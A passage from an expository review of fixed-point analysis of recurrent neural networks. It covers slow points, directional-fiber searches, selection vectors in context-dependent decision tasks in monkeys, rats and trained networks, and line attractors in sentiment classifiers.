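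Linearizing at a ghost requires an extra term, the small velocity at the ghost itself, which acts as a constant input. This term is usually negligible, but here it accounts for all of the drift because a displacement along $(1,1)$ has no linear effect. The approximation holds while $s$ is well below $\sqrt a$. When $s$ exceeds $\sqrt a$, the neglected $s^2$ term dominates and the state speeds up.

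### A sheet of slow points

The third trained network depended on slow points for its memory. It had 100 units and received one-second pulses with random values between $-1$ and $1$, at intervals of 5 to 30 seconds. A second input signalled when a pulse was present. After each pulse, the network had to output the average of the last two. It therefore had to remember two graded values, the latest pulse and the one before it, and replace the older value with the latest one when a new pulse arrived.

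An engineer might build this memory as a plane attractor, the two-dimensional version of a line attractor, with one direction for each value. Training produced an approximate version. The points that Sussillo and Barak found with $q$ below $10^{-4}$ formed a curved sheet. At each point, two modes had eigenvalues close to zero and the other 98 decayed quickly, so the state falls onto the sheet soon after a pulse and stays roughly where it lands.

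The search also found two fixed points on the sheet. One attracts the state along the sheet in both directions, while the other attracts it in one and repels it in the other. To see their influence, Sussillo and Barak had to run the network for 1,000 seconds, during which the state drifted slowly across the sheet. The task run that they plotted for comparison took about 30 seconds. Someone who looked only for exact fixed points would have found these two and missed the memory. (Even they may be ghosts. Their $q$ was around $10^{-21}$, too small for the difference to matter.)

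Trained networks can generally be expected to have slow points, because training usually requires a network to remember only until the end of a trial. Noise also makes a slow point harder to distinguish from a true fixed point, since random movement can easily be larger than the slow drift. Sussillo and Barak tested the sheet's robustness by adding random noise to the weights. The drift became faster, but the sheet was still recognizable.

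### Replacing the network with linear pieces

To test whether the slow points and their Jacobians capture how the averaging network works, Sussillo and Barak used them to build a substitute for the network. They collected 2,000 slow points from the sheet, each with $q$ just below $10^{-10}$. At every small time step, the substitute found the slow point closest to the current state and applied that point's linear system.

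They ran the full network for the one second of each pulse, then ran the network and the substitute separately for 20 seconds from the same state. The mean squared difference between the two was 0.0067 for the latest value and 0.074 for the older one. Taking square roots gives typical differences of about 0.08 and 0.27, for pulses that ranged from $-1$ to $1$. The linear pieces therefore reproduce the storage of a new value well, but the transfer of the old one only roughly. The test doesn't cover the network's response during a pulse, because the full nonlinear network was used for that period.

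The $10^{-10}$ cutoff was a compromise, because a stricter one would have made each linear system more accurate but left parts of the sheet without a nearby slow point.

### Packaged searches and directional fibers

The method spread partly because it became easy to use. Golub and Sussillo released *FixedPointFinder* (2018), a toolbox that runs the search on networks built with the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Such libraries compute gradients and Jacobians automatically, so analysts no longer have to derive them for each type of network.

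Researchers still use the same search. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026) applies it to a network with two rhythms. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues trained a memory network for each of many people, constraining its connections with a pattern derived from that person's brain scan. They used the speed function $q$ as a measurement and found that networks based on brains with a sharper division between sensory and association areas reached lower values of $q$ while holding a memory, and had smaller leading eigenvalues. The patients with schizophrenia in their data had a less sharp division, so they suggest that these patients' memory states may be less stable.

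A search from sampled states can miss fixed points, however many samples it uses. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, describe the numerical details of a different approach, which follows a curve through state space and collects the fixed points along it. They first choose a direction $c$. The *directional fiber* of $c$ is the set of all states whose velocity is parallel to $c$, in other words all solutions of

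$$f(v) = \alpha c$$

for some number $\alpha$. A fixed point solves this equation with $\alpha = 0$ whatever the direction, so every fiber contains every fixed point. There are $N$ equations for $N+1$ unknowns (the state and $\alpha$), so the solutions normally form a curve. The algorithm takes a short step along the curve's tangent, corrects the result with Newton's method, and repeats. Katz and Reggia prove that, under certain conditions on the weights and the Jacobian, a small enough step can't accidentally jump to another part of the curve.

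The earlier two-variable system with a saddle and two attractors shows both the appeal of the idea and a difficulty with it. For the direction $(1,0)$, the fiber is the straight line $x_2 = x_1/2$, and following it from end to end passes through all three fixed points, including the saddle. For the direction $(1,-2)$, the fiber is

$$x_2 = \frac{x_1}{2\,(2x_1^2 - 1)},$$

which breaks into three separate curves at $x_1 = \pm 0.71$. Each curve contains one fixed point, so an algorithm that starts on one of them will never reach the other two.

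In practice the two approaches find different fixed points. Katz and Reggia compared their fiber-following method with an existing solver that, like Sussillo and Barak's, looks for minima of the speed. In one network with 64 units, their method found 694 fixed points that the solver missed, and the solver found 476 that their method missed. Anyone using just one method would have had no sign that hundreds of points were missing.

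### Training a network to be linearized

Even with a complete list of fixed points, it is unclear which one to linearize around when the state lies between several of them. Smith and colleagues also point out that errors accumulate when a linearized system runs for many steps. Earlier studies therefore often restarted the linearized system from the network's true state at every step and predicted only the next state. In 2021, Smith and colleagues proposed training the network and its linear description together.

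Their model adds a second network, the *expansion network*, which takes the current state and returns a nearby point $e$. A switching linear system then updates its own state $a$ by linearizing the RNN around $e$:

$$a_t - e = J(e)\,(a_{t-1} - e) + J_{\text{in}}(e)\,(x_t - x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the frozen input. Training minimizes four quantities at once: the RNN's error on the task, the linear system's error on the task, the distance between their states, and the speed of the RNN at the points $e$. The last term makes the expansion network return fixed or slow points, so there is no need for a separate search afterwards.

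On a three-bit memory task, the linear system had less error when run through a whole trial than the usual method had when predicting one step at a time. But joint training also changed how the network solved the task. An ordinary GRU (a network whose units have learned gates that control what they keep) had attractors for the eight memories and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU had eight barely stable points, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and no saddles. At each point, inputs moved the state if they would flip a bit and otherwise had almost no effect. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU, its saddles also disappeared.

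The method is therefore useful for obtaining a network that one can analyze, but poorly suited to finding out how an existing network works. On a task that required adding up a stream of inputs, however, joint training left the layout of fixed points much the same. Smith and colleagues also suggest using the model to test the approach of linearizing around fixed points. If joint training can't produce an accurate linear description, the task may need dynamics that no set of these linearizations can describe.

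### Thresholds and the number of points

The number of points the search returns depends partly on settings the analyst chooses, such as the cutoff for $q$. Published cutoffs vary widely. Sussillo and Barak set a tolerance of $10^{-30}$ for the three-bit network and accepted slow points up to $10^{-4}$ in the averaging network. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* uses $10^{-8}$, the 2026 study of rhythms uses $10^{-10}$, and the software package rnntoolkit defaults to $10^{-12}$.

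These numbers are easier to judge as speeds. At $q = 10^{-4}$ the state moves 0.014 units per second, so at that speed it would travel 0.4 units in 30 seconds. At $q = 10^{-10}$ it would travel 0.0004 units. Whether either is slow enough depends on how long the task lasts and how far apart the stored values are. In the ghost example, a cutoff of $10^{-8}$ would accept a point that the state takes about 444 time units to pass. Such a point works as a fixed point in a short task, but it can't hold a memory through a long one.

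Comparing cutoffs between papers is also risky because the definition of $q$ varies. Maheswaranathan and colleagues divide the squared step by the number of units rather than by two, which makes $q$ 500 times smaller for the same movement in a network of 1,000 units. In a simulated flow, halving the time step also halves the movement per step, which divides $q$ by four even though the flow is unchanged. In the network with two rhythms, each unit has its own time constant, so slower units contribute less to $q$.

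The number of points found can also depend on how duplicates are merged. rnntoolkit treats points within 0.001 of each other as the same, whereas Katz and Reggia required every coordinate to agree to within about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Both rules give the same count for well-separated attractors, but a line or sheet of slow points has no correct count, and the number of "distinct" points mostly reflects the number of starting states and the merging distance. It is therefore sensible to repeat the search at several cutoffs and see which features persist. The code library renn supports this by returning a separate set of points for each tolerance.

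### Missing points and irrelevant ones

No general method can confirm that a search has found every fixed point. Sussillo and Barak found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states, but they might have missed a saddle that few of those searches could reach. The study of rhythms started from only six states per rhythm, the average state and five slightly displaced copies. This suited its aim of finding a fixed point near each rhythm, but was unlikely to reveal what lies between the two. An exact search is possible for certain networks with ReLU-type units, and *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) uses one to find all 17 fixed points of a network in which an approximate method usually missed some.

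The opposite problem is finding a point that exists but plays no part in the task. Starting the search from recorded states makes this less likely, but the optimization can still end far from where it started. Software often removes outliers for this reason. rnntoolkit does so by default, and renn can discard any point that has no other point nearby. But a saddle between two attractors may also be isolated, and deleting it removes the explanation of how the network switches between them. Following trajectories is a better test of relevance. In the three-bit network, the two points with four growing modes were real fixed points, but Sussillo and Barak could not identify any use for them.

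Running a network until it settles can also lead to irrelevant points. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) let the state of a navigating agent's network relax towards its attractors and tested how accurately the agent's position could be read from it. Accuracy began to fall after about 25 extra steps, because the slow states carried information about position that was missing from the attractors where the network would eventually settle.

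### When the input keeps changing

The navigation study also required a choice of which input to hold constant, because its agent was always moving and the network never received the same input for long. The researchers used the average of the four possible movement signals, which the network never received during the task.

The earlier one-unit network with $w = 1.1$ shows why freezing the input at its average can be the better choice. If the input alternates between $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ at every step, freezing it at $+0.1$ gives a fixed point near $0.70$, and freezing it at $-0.1$ gives one near $-0.70$. But a state that starts at $0.5$ settles into alternating between about $0.46$ and $0.54$, on either side of the fixed point at $0.50$ that the network has when the input is zero. If each input lasted for a hundred steps instead, the state would travel back and forth between $0.70$ and $-0.70$,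 and the fixed points for the two frozen inputs would explain its behavior well. The right input to freeze therefore depends on how quickly the input changes compared with the network's response.

Averaging does not help if the effect of interest happens in the few steps after a particular input. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied a network that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The network stores its running estimate of the sentiment on a line of slow points. The word "not" pushes the state off that line for roughly five to ten words, during which the network responds differently to a word like "good". The Jacobian at a slow point describes how the state returns to the line, but not how the network responds to the next word in the meantime. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore had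 to compute the effect of that word at the displaced state, which is neither a fixed point nor a slow point.

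## 2013–2025: how networks choose which evidence to integrate

The best-known result of fixed-point analysis concerns *context-dependent decision-making*, in which the same evidence should affect a choice in one situation but not in another. When the evidence is noisy, the best strategy is to add it up over time, or *integrate* it. A network solving this task therefore needs to keep a running total that only the relevant evidence can change lastingly.

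### Two questions about the same dots

For *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaque monkeys to judge moving coloured dots shown for three quarters of a second. On some trials the monkey had to report whether most of the dots were moving left or right, and on others whether most were red or green. A symbol on the screen showed which question applied, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The strengths of the motion and colour signals varied randomly from trial to trial. Over nearly 290,000 trials, both monkeys based their choices mainly on the relevant signal.

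A common explanation was that sensory areas filter out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the area that makes the decision. To test this, Mante and colleagues recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in choosing eye movements. They recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, which combine the activity of several neurons. Most of the recordings came from separate sessions, so they averaged each unit's response to each type of trial and combined the averages into one state, as if all the units had been recorded at the same time. They then used regression to find the directions in state space that corresponded to choice, motion, colour and context.

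While the dots were visible, the state moved gradually along the choice direction. The motion and colour signals also pushed it sideways, whether or not they were relevant. In monkey A, strong irrelevant motion pushed the state farther along the motion direction than medium relevant motion did. Yet the strong irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the choice, so filtering out irrelevant motion before it reached the prefrontal cortex could not explain the monkey's behaviour.

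Mante and colleagues also rejected two models in which context rotates either the input direction or the choice direction so that the two overlap only when the input is relevant, because both directions stayed nearly the same across contexts in the recordings. The motion results from monkey F agreed, but its colour and choice signals were hard to separate, so they could not rule out early filtering of colour in that animal. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) used a different statistical method and also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in the prefrontal cortex.

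### A line attractor for each context

To find a mechanism that fitted these recordings, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour inputs, along with two context inputs that indicated which sensory input was relevant. At the end of each trial it had to output $+1$ or $-1$. Both sensory inputs always entered at full strength, and the training did not specify how the network should ignore the irrelevant one.

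They searched for fixed points with the sensory inputs off and the context input held constant. Each context had its own row of fixed and slow points, which formed an approximate line attractor with a stable fixed point at each end, one for each choice. The two lines ran in nearly the same direction but lay in different parts of state space. Only one existed at a time, because each depended on a different context input.

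To see why only relevant evidence moved the state along the line, Mante and colleagues started the network at one of the fixed points and applied a one-millisecond pulse. A motion pulse initially moved the state a similar distance in the direction of the line in both contexts. As the state settled back onto the line, it moved farther in that direction in the motion context, but in the colour context it moved back close to where it had started. The network therefore ignored the irrelevant pulse by undoing its effect rather than by blocking it.

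In the recordings from the monkeys, the sideways displacement faded before the dots disappeared, but in the network it lasted as long as the input. Mante and colleagues suggest that it faded in the monkeys because sensory inputs to the prefrontal cortex weaken once the monkey has decided.

### The selection vector

A short calculation shows how much of a pulse remains after the state has settled. Let $\delta$ be the displacement that a pulse causes from a fixed point on the line. For a map, the Jacobian $J$ has a mode $r_1$ along the line with eigenvalue 1, while its other modes $r_2, \dots, r_N$ decay. Assuming that these modes are independent, one can write the displacement as a combination of them:

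$$\delta = c_1 r_1 + c_2 r_2 + \dots + c_N r_N .$$

After $k$ steps it has become

$$J^k\delta = c_1 r_1 + \lambda_2^k c_2 r_2 + \dots + \lambda_N^k c_N r_N .$$

Every term except the first shrinks to zero, so the pulse moves the state permanently by $c_1 r_1$.

To calculate $c_1$, put the modes side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. Then $\delta = Vc$, so $c = V^{-1}\delta$, and $c_1$ is the product of $\delta$ with the first row of $V^{-1}$. This row is the *selection vector* $s$, and

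$$c_1 = s \cdot \delta .$$

The selection vector $s$ is a *left eigenvector* of $J$, meaning a row vector that is only rescaled when multiplied by $J$ on the right. The modes in the columns of $V$ are *right eigenvectors*. Since $J = V\Lambda V^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, we have $V^{-1}J = \Lambda V^{-1}$, and the first row of this equation is $sJ = s$. It also follows from $V^{-1}V = I$ that $s \cdot r_1 = 1$ and that $s$ is perpendicular to every decaying mode.

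If $J$ is *normal*, as every symmetric matrix is, its right eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another. The line is then perpendicular to all the decaying modes, so the selection vector points along the line, and the lasting effect of a pulse is its projection onto the line. In a *non-normal* network, the decaying modes may not be perpendicular to the line. When they aren't, the state moves along the line as it settles, and the selection vector points in a different direction from the line.

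A two-dimensional example shows how this allows a network to select an input. Let the line have the direction $r = (1,0)$ in both contexts, and let a motion pulse displace the state by $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and a colour pulse by $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The two pulses have the same projection onto the line. The Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{motion context}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{colour context}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

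Their selection vectors are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the other mode disappears in one step.

| Pulse | Position along the line at once | One step later, motion context | One step later, colour context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | ½ | 0 | 1 |

In the motion context, the colour pulse lies along the decaying mode, $(1,-1)$, so it decays completely. The motion pulse equals $(1,0) - \tfrac12(1,-1)$. As the second term decays, the state moves from ½ to 1 along the line.

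The network's weights are the same in both contexts, but the context input can change the Jacobian by saturating different units. Saturation can weaken a connection but not reverse its sign, so two units could not switch between the two matrices above, though three units can. Suppose unit 1 holds the running total through a connection of weight 1 to itself, while unit 2 excites unit 1 with weight 1 and unit 3 inhibits unit 1 with weight $-1$. A motion pulse adds ½ to all three units. A colour pulse adds ½ to unit 1 and subtracts ½ from units 2 and 3.

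If the context input saturates unit 3, the selection vector is $(1,1,0)$, which keeps motion and erases colour. If it saturates unit 2 instead, the selection vector is $(1,0,-1)$, which keeps colour and erases motion. (This assumes that the units respond linearly when they are not saturated, and that a constant input to unit 1 cancels the saturated unit's steady output.)

### Selection without a perfect line

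Mante and colleagues also showed that this way of selecting inputs does not require a good line attractor. They trained a second network on strong evidence without internal noise, so it had little need to integrate. It developed a saddle instead of a line, and the state moved quickly from there to one of the two choices. They trained a third network to include an "urgency" signal that pushed it towards a decision as time passed. Its slow points lay along a curve, but the state drifted steadily along them towards a single attractor. In both networks, the selection vector of the slowest mode still determined which input affected the choice.

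Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that the row of slow points in a 100-unit network for this task is a one-dimensional slow manifold attached to a stable fixed point, rather than a line attractor. With the sensory inputs off, they found this fixed point near the network's starting state. With a steady sensory input on, the manifold contained two attractors, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. The relevant input shifted the unstable point so that the starting state lay in the basin of the correct choice.

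Marraffa and colleagues' account describes the response to a sustained input, while the selection vector describes the response to a small pulse, so both can be right. In both accounts, the projection of an input onto the line does not determine the choice. For one input strength, the projection in their network pointed towards the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly.

### Changing the input instead

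The selection-vector account assumes that a pulse displaces the state in the same way in both contexts. If context also changes the displacement, which is written $i$ from here on, there is another way to solve the task. The lasting effect of a pulse is $s \cdot i$, and it only has to be larger when the pulse is relevant. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, a study whose authors include Mante and Sussillo, split the difference between the two contexts as follows:

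$$s_{\text{rel}} \cdot i_{\text{rel}} - s_{\text{irr}} \cdot i_{\text{irr}} = \bar s \cdot \Delta i_{\parallel} + \bar s \cdot \Delta i_{\perp} + \Delta s \cdot \bar i .$$

A bar marks the average over the two contexts, and $\Delta$ marks the relevant value minus the irrelevant one. The change in the input is split into a part along the line, $\Delta i_{\parallel}$, and a part perpendicular to it, $\Delta i_{\perp}$. Pagan and colleagues call the three terms direct input modulation, indirect input modulation and selection vector modulation. The equation is an algebraic identity, so any network that solves the task with parallel lines in the two contexts must use some mixture of the three.

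The two-dimensional example can illustrate each term separately. Here it runs in continuous time, so the decaying mode shrinks as $e^{-t}$. In the relevant context, the selection vector is $(1,1)$ and the pulse displaces the state by $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The table gives three possible arrangements for the irrelevant context, all of which eventually erase the pulse completely.

| Mechanism | Selection vector when irrelevant | Displacement when irrelevant | Difference between contexts along the line |
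|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | $(1,1)$ | $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $1$ |
| Indirect input modulation | $(1,1)$ | $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ | $1 - e^{-t}$ |
| Selection vector modulation | $(1,-1)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $1 - e^{-t}$ |

With direct modulation of the input, context affects the position along the line immediately. With an indirect change in the input or a changed selection vector, the effect appears only as the state settles. Because these two mechanisms have the same time course, measuring the position along the line cannot distinguish them.

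The classification also depends on which variables describe the network's state. Mante and colleagues linearized the network using each unit's *activation*, its value before the squashing function. In these coordinates, a pulse causes the same displacement in every context, so any effect of context must be classified as a change in the selection vector. Pagan and colleagues used *firing rates*, the values after the squashing function. A pulse to a saturated unit barely changes its firing rate, so in these coordinates the displacement can depend on context.

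In firing rates, a motion pulse displaces the three-unit network's state by $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ in the motion context and by $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$ in the colour context, while the selection vector is $(1,1,-1)$ in both. The lasting effects are still 1 and 0, but the network now uses only indirect input modulation, whereas in the other coordinates it used only selection vector modulation. The network is also *rank one*, meaning that its connection matrix is the product of a single pair of vectors. According to Pagan and colleagues, all rank-one networks for this task rely on input modulation when described by their firing rates, and a changing selection vector requires rank two or higher. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) uses low-rank networks to study these mechanisms.

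Pagan and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks of 100 units, each from different random weights. Even when described by firing rates, most relied mainly on selection vector modulation, so the 2013 result holds for the networks this kind of training tends to produce. But Pagan and colleagues could also engineer the weights to produce any mixture of the three mechanisms. All these networks produced average trajectories that resembled the monkey recordings, so the resemblance Mante and colleagues found is weak evidence that their network and the brain share a mechanism.

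### Different solutions in different rats

To look for these differences in animals, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a sound-based version of the task. A rat heard short tones for 1.3 seconds, at about 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or right and was high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. In others, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The tones came at random but precisely recorded times, so the researchers could estimate how a single tone affected neural activity. The monkey recordings did not allow this, because the strength of the evidence was known only for the trial as a whole.

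They recorded 3,495 neurons from two frontal areas in seven rats. As in the monkeys, irrelevant evidence reached these areas, and the choice direction differed by only 1.6 degrees on average between the two contexts. For each rat, they estimated how far a tone moved the activity along the choice direction when it was relevant and when it was not. In some cases the two responses differed from the start, while in others the difference grew gradually. The pattern varied between rats, and a rat's pattern for location did not predict its pattern for pitch.

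The theory also predicts that if the difference between relevant and irrelevant tones develops slowly, a tone heard just before the decision should influence the choice by nearly the same amount in both contexts. Context should matter more for earlier tones. With direct input modulation, context should matter equally for early and late tones. Pagan and colleagues measured the effect of context over time from the rats' choices and fitted a straight line to it. They did the same for the neural responses.

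The two slopes should have opposite signs, and their correlation across the seven rats and two features was $-0.73$. The neural measure came from tones in the first half of each train and the behavioural measure from tones in the second half, so the correlation was not an artefact of using the same tones for both.

This is good evidence that the speed of selection differs between animals, though it rests on only 14 data points. For location or pitch alone, the correlation was $-0.71$ and only weakly significant ($P<0.1$). The neural data were also spread unevenly across rats, with one providing 2,047 neurons and another 54. Where context has an immediate effect, a slowly acting selection vector cannot be the whole explanation, although Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that very fast recurrent dynamics could look the same in their recordings. Where the effect is gradual, the 2013 mechanism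 and indirect input modulation both remain possible.

### A small circuit inside a large network

Long before 2013, researchers had built small models of context-dependent choice by hand. In many of them, a unit representing the context inhibits the units representing the irrelevant evidence. The monkey recordings seemed to rule this out because irrelevant evidence was still visible in the prefrontal cortex. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) presents a method to test whether a large network might nevertheless contain such a circuit.

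They trained a network of 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units on the motion and colour task. They then fitted a much smaller network to its activity, with two nodes each for context, motion, colour and choice. If $x$ is the activity of these eight nodes and $y$ the activity of the 50 units, the model assumes

$$y = Qx ,$$

where each column of $Q$ is the pattern of activity across the 50 units that represents one node. The eight nodes also have to produce the right choices through connections of their own. The fitting procedure used the large network's activity and output but had no access to its weights.

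The small circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in held-out activity. Each of its motion and colour nodes excited the choice node it supported. The colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes, and the motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes. To check that the large network worked in the same way, Langdon and Engel translated changes in the small circuit's connections into changes in the large network's weights. Strengthening the connection from node $j$ to node $i$, for example, means adding a multiple of $q_i q_j^{\mathsf T}$ to the weight matrix, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the corresponding columns of $Q$. These changes affected the large network's choices as the small circuit predicted.

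Langdon and Engel also fitted the model to the 2013 monkey recordings and found similar suppression of irrelevant evidence. They attribute the disagreement with the earlier analysis to its use of regression, which finds patterns of activity that correlate with a signal whether or not those patterns affect the choice. Irrelevant motion could therefore be clearly visible in one pattern of activity but suppressed in the pattern that drives the decision. Similarly, in the selection-vector account, a large input can have no lasting effect. In both accounts, the total amount of irrelevant activity does not show how well the brain is ignoring irrelevant evidence.

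The studies disagree about where selection takes place. In Pagan and colleagues' classification, an idealized version of Langdon and Engel's circuit uses only indirect input modulation, even though the inhibition comes from inside the recurrent network. The intervention on the weights is strong evidence for this mechanism in the network Langdon and Engel trained, but it does not establish that the 2013 network worked the same way.

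The case for inhibition in the monkeys is weaker because it depends on how well a model fits. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear dynamical models to prefrontal recordings from monkeys and found two explanations that performed equally well. Context changed the recurrent dynamics in one and subtly changed the inputs in the other. Trained networks often use the mechanism proposed in 2013, and the monkey recordings are consistent with it but do not rule out the alternative.

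### A separate line for each question

Triplett and Kay (2026), in *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment*, applied the same analysis to a task with more than two contexts. Their networks received a series of observations, each showing whether events A, B and C had happened. Some events caused others, in a pattern that was not shown to the network directly. A constant input specified which of six yes-or-no questions the network had to answer, such as "Does A cause B?" On new observations from three-event patterns, the networks answered correctly 95% of the time on average.

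Triplett and Kay searched for fixed points with the question present but no events occurring. Each question had its own approximate line attractor, with "no" at one end and "yes" at the other. Lines for questions about the same cause lay close together. Much like the pulses in the 2013 study, each observation pushed the state off the line, and the recurrent dynamics brought it back at a different point. When the question was whether A causes B, seeing A without B moved the state towards "no", and seeing both usually moved it towards "yes".

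In this task, however, no input is irrelevant the way colour is when the question is about motion. If C causes both A and B, A and B tend to happen together even though neither causes the other. When Triplett and Kay scrambled the timing of C in such cases, the networks became much worse at detecting whether A causes B. When A caused B and B caused C, the networks also tended to classify A as a direct cause of C, a mistake that people sometimes make.

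In the causal-judgment network, the effect of an observation also depended on the network's current answer. Once the state was close to the "no" end of the line for "Does A cause B?", every observation pushed it farther towards "no", even one in which A and B happened together. Triplett and Kay therefore had to calculate the effect of each observation at every fixed point along the line. In the 2013 network, the selection vector pointed in nearly the same direction all along the line, so a pulse had a similar effect wherever the state was.

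## 2019–2026: text classifiers and networks trained on many tasks

In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied fixed-point analysis to networks that judge whether a review is favourable, extending the method from laboratory experiments to ordinary written language. As with judging noisy dots, the network has to add up evidence that arrives in pieces.

### Sentiment as a position on a line

They trained networks to label texts as positive or negative, using 500,000 reviews from Yelp, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They compared a plain ("vanilla") recurrent network with three gated ones: the GRU, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the update gate network. For each type of network and each dataset, they analyzed the trained network that did best on validation data.

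Plots of single units in the LSTM looked uninterpretable. Over 1,000 Yelp reviews, two or three directions in state space accounted for about 90% of the variation in the network's state, far fewer than were needed before training. With the input held at zero, a search starting from states the network had visited found about 500 slow points, which lay along a curve running in the direction that the output layer reads. When the network was started from randomly chosen states and run without input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps, so it spends most of a review close to this curve.

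The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of such a review, the slowest mode retains 84% of the first word's effect on it, and the next two each retain 17%. The curve is therefore an approximate line attractor for texts of this length.

The selection vector from the previous section gives the lasting effect of each word. Let $r_1$ be the direction of the line, $s$ its selection vector and $w$ the output weights. In the linear approximation, a word $x$ that the network reads $k$ steps before the end adds

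$$\lambda_1^k\,(w \cdot r_1)\,(s \cdot J_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

to the final score. Since $\lambda_1$ is about 0.999, the first factor stays close to 1, and a word counts for almost the same amount wherever it appears. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed $s \cdot J_{\text{in}}\,x$ for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. Positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign and neutral words gave values near zero, all along the line.

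A *bag-of-words* model, one of the oldest methods of classifying text, gives each word a fixed value and adds up the values. The line attractor lets a recurrent network implement such a model.

### How much accuracy the line explains

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also trained ordinary bag-of-words models, so one can see how far counting alone goes. The table gives accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | Bag of words | Vanilla | Update gate | GRU | LSTM |
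|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

On Yelp, the gated networks were about two percentage points more accurate than counting. On IMDB, counting beat all four recurrent networks, so their accuracy there is no evidence that they benefited from word order. All four architectures used much the same mechanism, although the vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. This similarity is less surprising given that a method as simple as counting does nearly as well as any of them.

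Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that a linearized version of the LSTM classified reviews much worse than the LSTM itself. Its prediction of the next state was off by about 10% even when it was restarted from the LSTM's true state at every step, and these errors accumulated when it ran through a whole review. However, a linear network trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so linear dynamics are good enough for most of the task.

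### Words that change other words

A bag-of-words model can't distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good" because the two phrases contain the same words, but the gated networks in a 2020 study by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo could. When the researchers shuffled the words of each Yelp review, the accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4%, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model. The vanilla network lost almost no accuracy.

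To isolate the effect, they invented a small language in which "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome" have the values $-2$, $-1$, 0, 1 and 2. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four words. They trained a GRU to output the running total for random sequences of 50 words. The table shows how this task scores the review "extremely good not the bad".

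| Word | Its effect | Total from counting alone | Correct total | State after the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extremely | doubles the next word | 0 | 0 | off the line |
| good | $+1$, doubled to $+2$ | 1 | 2 | back on the line |
| not | reverses the next four words | 1 | 2 | off the line |
| the | 0 | 1 | 2 | still off the line |
| bad | $-1$, reversed to $+1$ | 0 | 3 | off the line for two more words |

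Counting gives a neutral result, while the correct total is clearly favourable. "Good" and "bad" move the state along the line, while "extremely" and "not" push it off the line. This displacement changes the effect of later words, as "not" did in the review network described earlier. It lasts for exactly as many words as the modifier should affect, which is one for "extremely" and four for "not". The GRU had a very fast mode for "extremely" and a pair of oscillating modes for "not". Removing the state's component along the modes for a modifier eliminated that modifier's effect.

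In the network trained on real reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first had to identify the modifier words. They fed each of the 10,000 most common words to the network at a point on the line and measured how much the word changed the input Jacobian $J_{\text{in}}$, which determines the response to the next word. Most words changed it very little. The exceptions included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious words such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

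They summarized the effect of a displacement with the formula

$$J_{\text{in}}(h) \approx J_{\text{in}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big(m_p \cdot (h - h^*)\big)\, A_p ,$$

where $h^*$ is a point on the line, each $m_p$ is a direction leading away from it, and each $A_p$ is a fixed matrix. On the line the sum is zero, and words have their usual effect. After a modifier, the sum is proportional to the distance from the line, so the modification fades as the state returns. Three such terms captured 98% of the changes in $J_{\text{in}}$ across all the modifiers.

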